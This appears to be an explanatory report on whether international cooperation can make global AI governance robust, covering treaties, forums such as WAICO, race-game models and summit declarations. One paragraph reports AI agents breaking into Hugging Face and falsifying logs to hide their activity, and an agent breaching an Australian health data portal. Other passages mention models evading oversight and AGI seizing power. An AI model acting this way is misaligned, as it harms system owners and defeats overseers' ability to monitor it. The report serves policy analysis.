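# Whether International Cooperation and Shared Priorities Can Make Global AI Governance More Robust

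## What is global AI governance, and what would make it more robust?

Global AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices that states and other actors use to jointly steer artificial intelligence across borders. It includes treaties, technical guidance from international organisations, declarations that ministers sign at summits, and direct lines that officials in one capital can use to warn those in another. Much of the recent activity concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

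### Why frontier AI crosses borders

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations, run on specialised chips in data centres that can cost billions of dollars. People in the field call the chips and the processing "compute". Few firms can pay for it on this scale, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The chips come from even fewer companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs the largest share of them. TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan, which requires a type of lithography machine, used to print circuits onto silicon, that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

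A government outside this chain can regulate how its own citizens and companies use AI, but it has almost no say in how developers build and test the systems. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, objected to that in July 2026. "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," he said of AI, as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. But concentration also helps anyone who wants rules, because an agreement on how developers train frontier models would need only a few of the right signatures to cover most of the activity.

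The bottleneck disappears once training ends, because the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that is easy to copy. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on far less hardware than training required, and nobody can recall the copies. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so a hospital in one country may depend on safety tests that a company ran in another country under that country's law.

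Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, add a more direct problem. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, during a safety exercise nearly 700 agents running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian case better illustrates the cross-border problem, since the system belonged to a company in one country and the data belonged to the government of another.

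### From a statement to a treaty

Governments can set out common aims in documents that bind them to very different degrees. A shared priority statement, the weakest form, is a declaration, set of principles or communiqué that names common aims without creating legal duties. A government that signs one and then does the opposite may still damage its reputation.

Soft law is a step closer to binding law than a list of aims. It consists of norms that are meant to guide conduct but do not bind anyone, though they may later become law. One example is the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income democracies. The border between aims and soft law is blurred in practice, because a list of aims can become soft law once regulators and courts begin to consult it. It can then become binding if a parliament copies its wording into a statute or negotiators put it into a treaty.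 A norm can also become customary international law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty, though this happens more slowly and requires states to follow the norm consistently and in the belief that the law requires it.

A treaty is an agreement under international law that binds its parties. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to take on legal duties, so its title is a poor guide. A convention, a protocol and a pact can all be treaties, while a document titled "accord" may be purely political. Binding commitments can also exist without a treaty. The EU's AI Act, for example, is legislation that applies across the member states and to foreign companies that sell AI systems there.

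Treaties acquire their force in steps, and years can pass between one step and the next.

Signing a treaty usually confirms its text and signals an intention to join, but it does not oblige a state to do so. Even so, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, a signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This rule comes from Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

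Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. It normally follows approval at home, which is much harder to get in some countries than in others. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, while in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The state then hands a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. Unless the treaty forbids it, a state may also attach a reservation when it signs or ratifies, which excludes or changes the effect of a particular clause for that state.

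A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Treaties among many states often require a minimum number of ratifications first. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs five, including at least three from the organisation's members, and Portfolio reports that only the EU had deposited one by September 2026.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body headquartered in Shanghai, on 16 July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reported. Russia then accepted the agreement, a step equivalent to ratification. Its prime minister signed a decree,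 and Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* adds that the foreign ministry had to notify China, the depositary. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November both as the day the decree took effect and as the day the agreement enters into force. A Russian decree can set its own effective date, but the agreement's entry into force depends on the agreement's terms, so the report is weak evidence that the agreement binds anyone yet.

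The next step is domestic implementation, which for AI is likely to require most of the work. Some treaties apply directly in a country's courts, but others have no effect there until the legislature passes a law, and if it refuses, the state breaks its promise. Companies train most frontier models, so a duty on a government will usually achieve little without a domestic rule that binds them. This is also true of arrangements well short of a treaty. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before the United States and China could warn each other of serious AI incidents, both would need domestic systems that oblige companies to report them.

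Most modern treaties specify how a party may withdraw and how much notice it must give. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires at least twelve months' notice. A government that loses interest in a shared priority statement can stop following it without any such procedure.

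### The forums

Governments discuss AI in many places at once. The main ones differ in who belongs and in what they can legally do.

| Forum | Membership | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations (UN) | 193 states | General Assembly resolutions on AI only recommend; the Security Council can bind all members on matters of peace and security |
| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income democracies | Can adopt decisions that bind members; its AI Principles are a non-binding recommendation |
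| G7 | United States, Japan, Germany, United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada; the EU also takes part | None; its communiqués are political |
| G20 | 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union | None; its communiqués are political |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI convention is open to others | Drafts treaties that bind the states that ratify them |
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; each host invites | None; its declarations are political |
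| WAICO | 38 founding members | A treaty-based organisation; its founding does not show a power to bind members on AI |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | None; a channel for talks and warnings |

The table shows a gap between the forums that include both the United States and China and those with firmer legal tools. Both countries take part in the UN, the G20 and their own dialogue, and summit hosts have invited both. Of these, only the UN can impose a duty on its members, through the Security Council, where both countries hold a veto. The OECD and the Council of Europe have firmer legal tools, but China belongs to neither. The bilateral dialogue is the newest of the eight. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two countries were establishing a direct channel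 for warnings about serious AI incidents.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental international organisation. That status lets a body exist apart from its members, but does little to establish whether it can give them orders. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article, argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority.

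Scholars call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single one in charge. In civil aviation, by contrast, one UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets technical standards for practically every state. No institution has that role in AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a regime complex to work by Raustiala and Victor in 2004. It also cites a 2025 study by Geith and colleagues that coded more than a hundred institutions for AI and found them concentrated in Europe, with only a weak division of labour.

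Whether this overlap is a defect is disputed. Cihon and colleagues compared a single central body with a fragmented field in 2020 and found that overlap lets forums experiment and adapt, but also has real drawbacks. One drawback is that a state unhappy with the rules in one forum can turn to another or create a new one. Political scientists call the second move competitive regime creation, and Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO this way. Their draft, written mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, classifies fifteen AI bodies and instruments by how states can join. Four, including the G7's AI process and the Council of Europe convention, admit states on the basis of shared values such as democracy and human rights. Another four, including two UN initiatives and WAICO as China had proposed it, are open to any state.

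### Five tests of robustness

Governance is robust to the extent that it passes five tests: participation, obligation, verification, response to violations, and durability. These tests are not a legal standard, but readers can use them to compare a summit declaration with a treaty, or a hotline with an inspectorate, on the same terms.

Participation means that the states that matter to a rule take part, so the number of members is a poor measure of it. For a rule on training frontier models, these are the states that host the developers, the large data centres or part of the chip supply chain. For a rule on police use of AI, nearly every state matters. According to The Business Times, WAICO's first 29 signatories included no G7 or EU members. A rule on frontier training agreed among those 29 could have covered Chinese developers but would have left out every American one.

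Obligation means a binding duty worded precisely enough to show when a state has broken it. Even a ratified treaty fails this test if it only requires parties to "take appropriate measures", because that wording leaves a government free to do almost anything.

Verification is how parties check that others are keeping the agreement, and it can range from self-reporting to inspections inside data centres. Response to violations is what the other parties do after finding a breach, such as complaining in a committee, going to a tribunal, suspending the offender's benefits or imposing trade penalties. The two are separate because a state can be caught in clear breach and face no consequences.

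Durability means that an agreement survives political change. It depends on the exit terms and on whether the rules can be revised as the technology changes. Suppose a treaty applies to any model trained with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, often counted in FLOP. As developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations, capable systems will fall below the threshold, and the treaty can stay in force for decades while covering less and less of what its drafters feared.

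An agreement can do well on some of these tests because it does badly on others. Two hypothetical treaties illustrate this. The strict one requires its parties to license every large training run and admit foreign inspectors, punishes breaches with trade penalties, and allows no exit for ten years. Twelve countries join, which together hold a tenth of the world's frontier compute. The loose one asks its parties to promote safe AI and to report on their efforts when they see fit. It has no inspectors or penalties, and a party can leave with a month's notice, though none has much reason to. Every country joins. The strict treaty passes on obligation, verification and response but fails on participation. The loose one has full participation and may last a long time, but it achieves very little on the other tests.

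Whether the strict or the loose treaty does more good depends on numbers that nobody would know in advance. As a crude estimate, if danger is proportional to frontier compute and the strict treaty halves the danger from the 10 per cent of compute it covers, worldwide danger falls by 5 per cent. The loose treaty covers all frontier compute, so it would need to reduce danger by only 5 per cent to have the same effect. If developers respond to the strict rules by moving half of the covered work to countries outside the treaty, the strict treaty's reduction drops to 2.5 per cent. But without inspectors, nobody can tell whether the loose treaty has reduced danger by 5 per cent or not at all.

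Real AI governance bodies show a faint version of the same pattern. Guey and colleagues score each of their fifteen cases from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four that admit members by shared values average 3.5 points, compared with 2 for the four open to any state. This evidence is thin because the groups are tiny and WAICO's score predates its founding agreement. Another limitation is that the score measures formal structure rather than obligation. The Global Partnership on AI, a values-based club launched in 2020, scores 4 although it cannot bind its members.

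Either kind of treaty can change over time, which further complicates the choice. States sometimes start with a broad framework convention and add strict protocols later. On climate change, they adopted a framework convention in 1992 and then set specific limits on emissions in the Kyoto Protocol. A strict club can also start small and draw in other states if its members get something that outsiders want.

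## Why would countries gain by acting together?

A government that accepts common rules on AI gives up some freedom to act, so it has reason to join only if it gets something in return that it could not get alone. Advocates say cooperation can protect countries from harm that starts abroad, help them escape races in which developers cut safety to get ahead, and provide benefits that are too expensive for one country or require a larger market than it has. Which of these matters most depends on the country. For example, a country with no AI industry has much to fear from harm that starts abroad, but it has no developers in the race.

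### Harm that starts abroad

An American law that made American developers contain their agents could protect Australians too, so neither the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's health data portal nor the attack on Hugging Face proves that states need a treaty. But American legislators answer to American voters, who bear only part of the damage when an American system fails, so the legislators are likely to require less caution than the world as a whole would want. Their law also wouldn't cover agents from other countries.

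*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes far larger harms. It discusses a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and to the superintelligence that might soon follow. Such a race would expose the United States and China to being overtaken, to war, and to losing control of AI altogether. A loss of control would hurt bystanders as much as the racers.

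Rendall and colleagues argue that uncertainty about AI could lead to war. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count planes and missiles, so two rivals may each conclude that they are stronger and expect to win. A government might also fear that its rival's AI will soon locate its missile submarines, and feel pressure to strike while it still can. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts AI could find the submarines, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence, but they reply that an unfounded fear can still make a state quick to fire in a crisis. In a collection from the research organisation RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. Rendall and colleagues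 partly agree, because AI could help monitor arms agreements and might be less prone to the misjudgements that lead people into wars.

How much cooperation a shared danger requires depends on whose efforts determine the outcome. The economist Scott Barrett, in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), used this distinction to sort global public goods, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for them. The right-hand column below extends his scheme to AI, which he was not writing about.

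| What sets the level of protection | Example outside AI | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest member | Eradicating smallpox, which fails if one country keeps the virus circulating | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model from leaking |
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI |
| The sum of efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Reducing the worldwide volume of AI-enabled fraud |

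Suppose ten countries hold copies of a model that could help someone design a pathogen. If nine guard it well and the tenth does not, a thief goes to the tenth, and the other nine have wasted much of their effort. They would do better to pay for the tenth country's security than to improve their own. A method for controlling advanced AI is different because one laboratory can find it and publish it for everyone. A rich state might well fund that research without any agreement, since its own gain would justify the cost. Efforts against fraud add up across countries, and each country's contribution is a small part of the total, which tempts every government to leave the work to others.

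A single danger can belong to different rows at different stages. One good effort is enough to discover a control method, but every developer of dangerous systems then has to use it, so safety depends on the least careful developer. Sharing research is therefore the easy part of cooperation on AI safety, and agreement on it is little evidence that states will manage the rest.

The risk of an accident during a race does not fit neatly into any of the rows. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats it as a weighted sum of the winner's and loser's caution, with the winner's counting for between half and all of the total. As the loser's share grows, each state keeps less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care. The paper gives an older example of the same effect. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions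 much further than nitrogen oxides, because a country that cuts sulphur keeps more of the benefit.

These arguments for cooperation conflict with sovereignty, most sharply where the weakest member sets everyone's level of protection, because protection then depends on changes in the countries least willing to make them. A government that thinks the danger is remote would have to restrict its own companies because foreigners are afraid. Even Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, which favours closer ties, accepts that countries legitimately differ in their priorities, legal traditions and economies. But the sovereignty objection seems to me to treat domestic policy and exported danger too much alike. How a country's police use AI is largely its own affair. When a foreign agent is in its government's systems, however, Australia can invoke sovereignty too.

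Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, tries to avoid the problem by starting with an agreement only to prevent an AI system from escaping control and destroying civilisation or much of it. The agreement would leave out human rights and every other value that divides governments. She argues that compromise is easier because the danger is remote. That is probably true of signing the agreement, but a government that thinks a disaster unlikely also has less reason to keep its word once restraint means giving something up.

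### A two-state game

A small game makes this trade-off precise. The numbers are invented for illustration and estimate nothing.

Two states each choose, once and at the same time, whether to race or to restrain their AI development. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing can also cause a disaster that costs each state an amount D, whichever of them caused it. The probability of disaster is zero if both restrain, 0.25 if one races and 0.30 if both do. One state's expected payoffs are then:

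| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 − 0.25D |
| Race | 5 − 0.25D | 2 − 0.30D |

If the other state shows restraint, racing is the better choice when 5 − 0.25D is greater than 3, which is true when D is below 8. If the other state races, racing is the better choice when 2 − 0.30D is greater than 1 − 0.25D, which is true when D is below 20.

Below 8, then, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Trust does not help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can make both states keep an agreement.

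When D is between 8 and 20, each state does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone, but racing leaves both much worse off. Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. At D = 9, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is at least 69 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 50 per cent at D = 10, 29 per cent at D = 12 and 9 per cent at D = 16. In this range, visits, warnings and openness about plans can change what states do even without penalties.

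Above 20, a state holds back even if its rival races. If the leading governments believed they were in that range, they would hold back without a treaty.

Beliefs about the size of the disaster matter as much as its real size. Suppose one state thinks D is 12 and knows that its rival thinks it is 6. The rival will race regardless, so the more worried state races too. The same thing happens if both think D is 12 but each wrongly believes that the other thinks it is 6. A joint scientific assessment could correct that mistake by showing each government what the other already believes, even if it produced no new findings. But even an honest assessment could backfire if it convinced both states that D was below 8.

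The upper threshold depends on the 0.05 that a second racer adds to the probability of disaster. If the second racer added only 0.01, a state whose rival was racing would have reason to hold back only if D were above 100. If it added nothing, the second state would join the race however large the disaster.

### What formal race models find

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models that last possibility. The race has already begun, and two players choose when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes nearly everything, while a failure ruins both. Because the loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, it cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. Players therefore deploy in some situations where they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls these situations the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the potential disaster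 gets worse. On this account, smaller disasters, known in the field as warning shots, would not slow anyone down.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs, either by making a player liable for unsafe deployment or by giving the loser a share of the winner's gains. The liability would have to reach 2D, the two players' combined loss. Tan concedes that nobody could collect after an existential disaster but expects the threat of liability to deter unsafe deployment. That seems optimistic for states, since it is hard to say who would collect from the US or Chinese government even after a lesser disaster.

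Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. As Tan summarises it, they found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that does not act as its designers intend, exceeds the first mover's advantage. The illustrative game has the same threshold at D = 8, where the expected loss from racing alone is 2, equal to what the lone racer gains over mutual restraint. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Abraham and colleagues study players who have not yet started to race, whereas Tan's players already have. If both are right, governments will find it much easier to reach an agreement before either believes that the other has started.

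*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can each cooperate or sabotage the other. In this game, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

In all these games a player either cooperates or does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how careful to be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity". If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0, so a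 team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

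The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when they differ widely in skill (a high μ), because they then gain little by skimping on precautions. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals also makes it more dangerous, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, whereas a team that knows nothing has less reason to take risks. This is awkward for advocates of cooperation, who usually want states to be more open with each other.

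Emery-Xu and colleagues show that Armstrong and colleagues' result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If luck also plays a part, a small lead matters less and there is less to gain from cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the strength of the link between performance and victory "decisiveness". With the parameter values in their main comparison, open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy at low and moderate decisiveness. It becomes more dangerous only when decisiveness is high, as it may be near the end of a race.

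They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. This secrecy fed the race, as the United States rushed to build missiles and by 1961 had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. But the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched publicly in 1957, also sped up an American programme, because it revealed a close rival. The cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

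It is hard to say which condition AI is in now. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and in 2023 they warned against hype because experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time until AGI arrives have since fallen fast, and that many people now expect it within ten years. This weakens the case for assuming low decisiveness. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out agreements. They note that where states can make deals, information sometimes lets each make its restraint conditional on the other's, which could make openness useful even late in a race.

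Hostility between rivals matters in nearly all of this work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Talks that reduce hostility may therefore lower the danger even if they produce no rules. However, none of the models uses data from actual AI development, and they treat each state as a single developer, although the United States and China both have more than one.

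### Is racing in anyone's interest?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing to build AGI is a mistake even for a purely selfish country. The case for racing is coherent and rests on four assumptions, which the paper grants at first: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first gets a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is racing already or soon will be.

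Much of the argument for acting together concerns dangers that technical safety research cannot remove. Such research might stop AGI from seizing power on its own, but it would not by itself stop a small group from using obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival from starting a preventive war, a series of disruptions from bringing down institutions, or people from gradually handing over decisions until they could no longer take them back. Racing also leaves less time for the technical work. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Advocates of racing answer that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to control them. That may be so, but better models do not speed up lawmaking or diplomacy.

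They also doubt that getting ahead would bring lasting dominance. A small lead may not be enough to dominate, and a large one is hard to keep when foreign spies can steal a model's weights and a desperate rival can sabotage or bomb a data centre.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by revising a payoff table step by step. They ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs rather than their size.

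| Step in the argument | Neither races | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the arguments about risk | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After the doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The argument depends on its last step. After the arguments about risk, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival restrains and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. After the doubts about the prize, racing and restraint tie if the rival restrains, but racing is still better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer dominant at this point, which is strictly correct, but a state would still never do worse by racing than by restraining. The last step turns the game into a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint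 from 3 to 5. It does this on the ground that cooperation is feasible and beneficial, which is exactly what their opponents deny. Mutual racing remains stable even in the stag hunt.

In another respect, they understate their case, because they reduce the payoff for risk when two states race but not when one races alone, even though a lone racer can also cause a disaster. In the illustrative game, reducing the lone racer's payoff too is enough to make mutual restraint stable once D exceeds 8, with no extra reward for cooperating.

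They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to, and that restraint makes a rival less likely to start. Their evidence in 2025 was that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that staff still moved between laboratories and countries, and that developers published the weights of many leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A secret programme would be hard to see from outside, so this is only weak evidence. American rhetoric is evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. If Beijing takes such statements at face value, it has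 a reason to begin the race that Washington believes is already under way. I think this is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but a much weaker one for holding back without one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AGI that did what people wanted could help cure diseases and speed up economic growth. A pause postpones those gains for everyone. In the illustrative game, if this delay lowers the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 2, the loss from the disaster has to exceed 12, rather than 8, before restraint is stable. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, expressed concern about both innovation and rivals in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

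Some of his competitors want to go more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A company that slowed down while others carried on would lose its position, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down alone. This behaviour fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which each player hopes that a rule will bind the rest. A leading company may also like a slower pace because it makes a lead easier to keep.

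### Benefits too large for one country

The economic case for cooperation doesn't depend on the risk of disaster. Brookings argues that data, computing capacity and talent work better at scale, so governments that build everything separately duplicate each other's spending and end up with less. Divergent rules also raise costs, because a company may have to build a different version of its model for each market. Large firms can absorb that expense more easily than small ones. Brookings suggests that compatible rules could allow a single product to combine a language model from Canada, video analysis from Japan and network analysis from France. Governments could also pool money and data for research on climate change or pandemics.

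Much of this argument is now dated. Brookings put worldwide corporate investment in AI at 60 billion dollars in 2020, and a few companies have since reached the necessary scale without a treaty. The argument is stronger today for countries such as Canada, Japan and France, which might together afford what none of them could alone. But under this argument they have no particular reason to include China. Brookings wanted cooperation among like-minded countries, partly to resist authoritarian governments' use of AI. Such a group could collect most of the economic gains while leaving the most dangerous race unchanged.

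Opponents of common rules argue that when countries regulate differently, each can learn from the others, and a bad rule does limited damage. Mistakes in a worldwide rule affect every country, and the rule is slow to change. Brookings wants to reduce these differences but partly agrees, proposing that countries share basic principles while still competing over solutions. Regulatory competition works well if the country that chooses a lax rule also suffers the consequences. A government that lets its hospitals buy unreliable diagnostic software mainly harms its own patients, and its neighbours can learn from the result. If a government lets developers release agents capable of breaking into foreign networks, much of the damage falls on other countries. The case for a common minimum is therefore much stronger for containing dangerous systems than for most ordinary uses of AI.

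### The danger of too much unity

In the race models, fewer teams usually mean less danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. Taken to its extreme, this advice is worrying, because a single project for the whole world would end the race but leave no rival able to restrain that project. Their model omits this risk because it counts only accidents as disasters. It does not include the possibility that people build AI that works perfectly and then use it to rule everyone else, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among their catastrophic risks.

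Bayer observes that international bodies are effective when they control a bottleneck that others depend on. One of her examples is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and can make a disobedient party's domains stop working. A body with a similar hold over advanced chips could make states comply with safety rules, but anyone who captured that body could also use it to force other demands on them.

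This objection applies much more strongly to a single shared project than to mutual restraint. Two rivals that limit their own development and inspect each other remain separate powers, and each keeps the means to resist if the other cheats. Mutual restraint is less reassuring for third countries. A pact in which the United States and China also stopped everyone else from training frontier models could end the race between them but leave the other 191 members of the United Nations dependent on those two countries.

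## Which priorities do governments actually share?

Countries can gain from acting together even when they want different things from it. Governments that fear losing control of a frontier model have often signed the same declarations as governments that fear never getting access to one. The AI summits are the clearest record of how that happened, because many of the same countries met four times between November 2023 and February 2026 and rewrote their common aims each time.

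### Four summit declarations

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write risk-based policies at home, though each country could choose its own approach. The United States and China both agreed, as did India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but Russia did not take part.

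The second summit, in South Korea in May 2024, produced a declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers, neither of which China joined. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, contains both texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU listed safety, innovation and inclusivity together and promised to protect democratic values. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that was more specific about danger than those from any summit before or since. They described two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such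 risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

The next summit was held in Paris in February 2025, and its statement contains no thresholds. Its six priorities begin with wider access to AI and include fair competition, jobs, the environment and better coordination among international bodies. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 signatories. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

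Britain and the United States refused to sign the international AI declaration for different reasons. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a fuller treatment of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to tell which sentence the government objected to. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly thought the text contained too much about multilateralism, inclusivity and diversity. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Adding more on security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would not have addressed the American objections.

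A year later in New Delhi, 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development endorsed a declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The countries included the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The text is about spreading AI's benefits through cheaper access, training, scientific research and economic growth. It does not contain the words "safe", "human-centric" or "human rights", all of which are in the Bletchley text. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The endorsers only "take note" of most of the new platforms and guidelines it lists, which in diplomatic language implies neither approval nor a promise.

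| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28, then New Zealand in October 2024 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 90 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme risk | "Catastrophic" harm | Severe risks and thresholds | Absent | Absent |
| Human rights | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
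| Access for poorer countries | Present | Present | First priority | Main theme |

Nineteen countries, counting New Zealand, agreed to a text at every summit. They range from France and Japan to India, Indonesia and Kenya, but do not include the United States or China, which together have nearly all the frontier developers. Those two countries have agreed to the same summit text only twice, at the first and last summits.

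Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the summit series as a move from safety towards the spread of AI and its use for development. The emphasis did shift that way, but access for poorer countries was already in the Bletchley text and is one of the few aims that appear in all four summit texts. The biggest change was in what governments left out.

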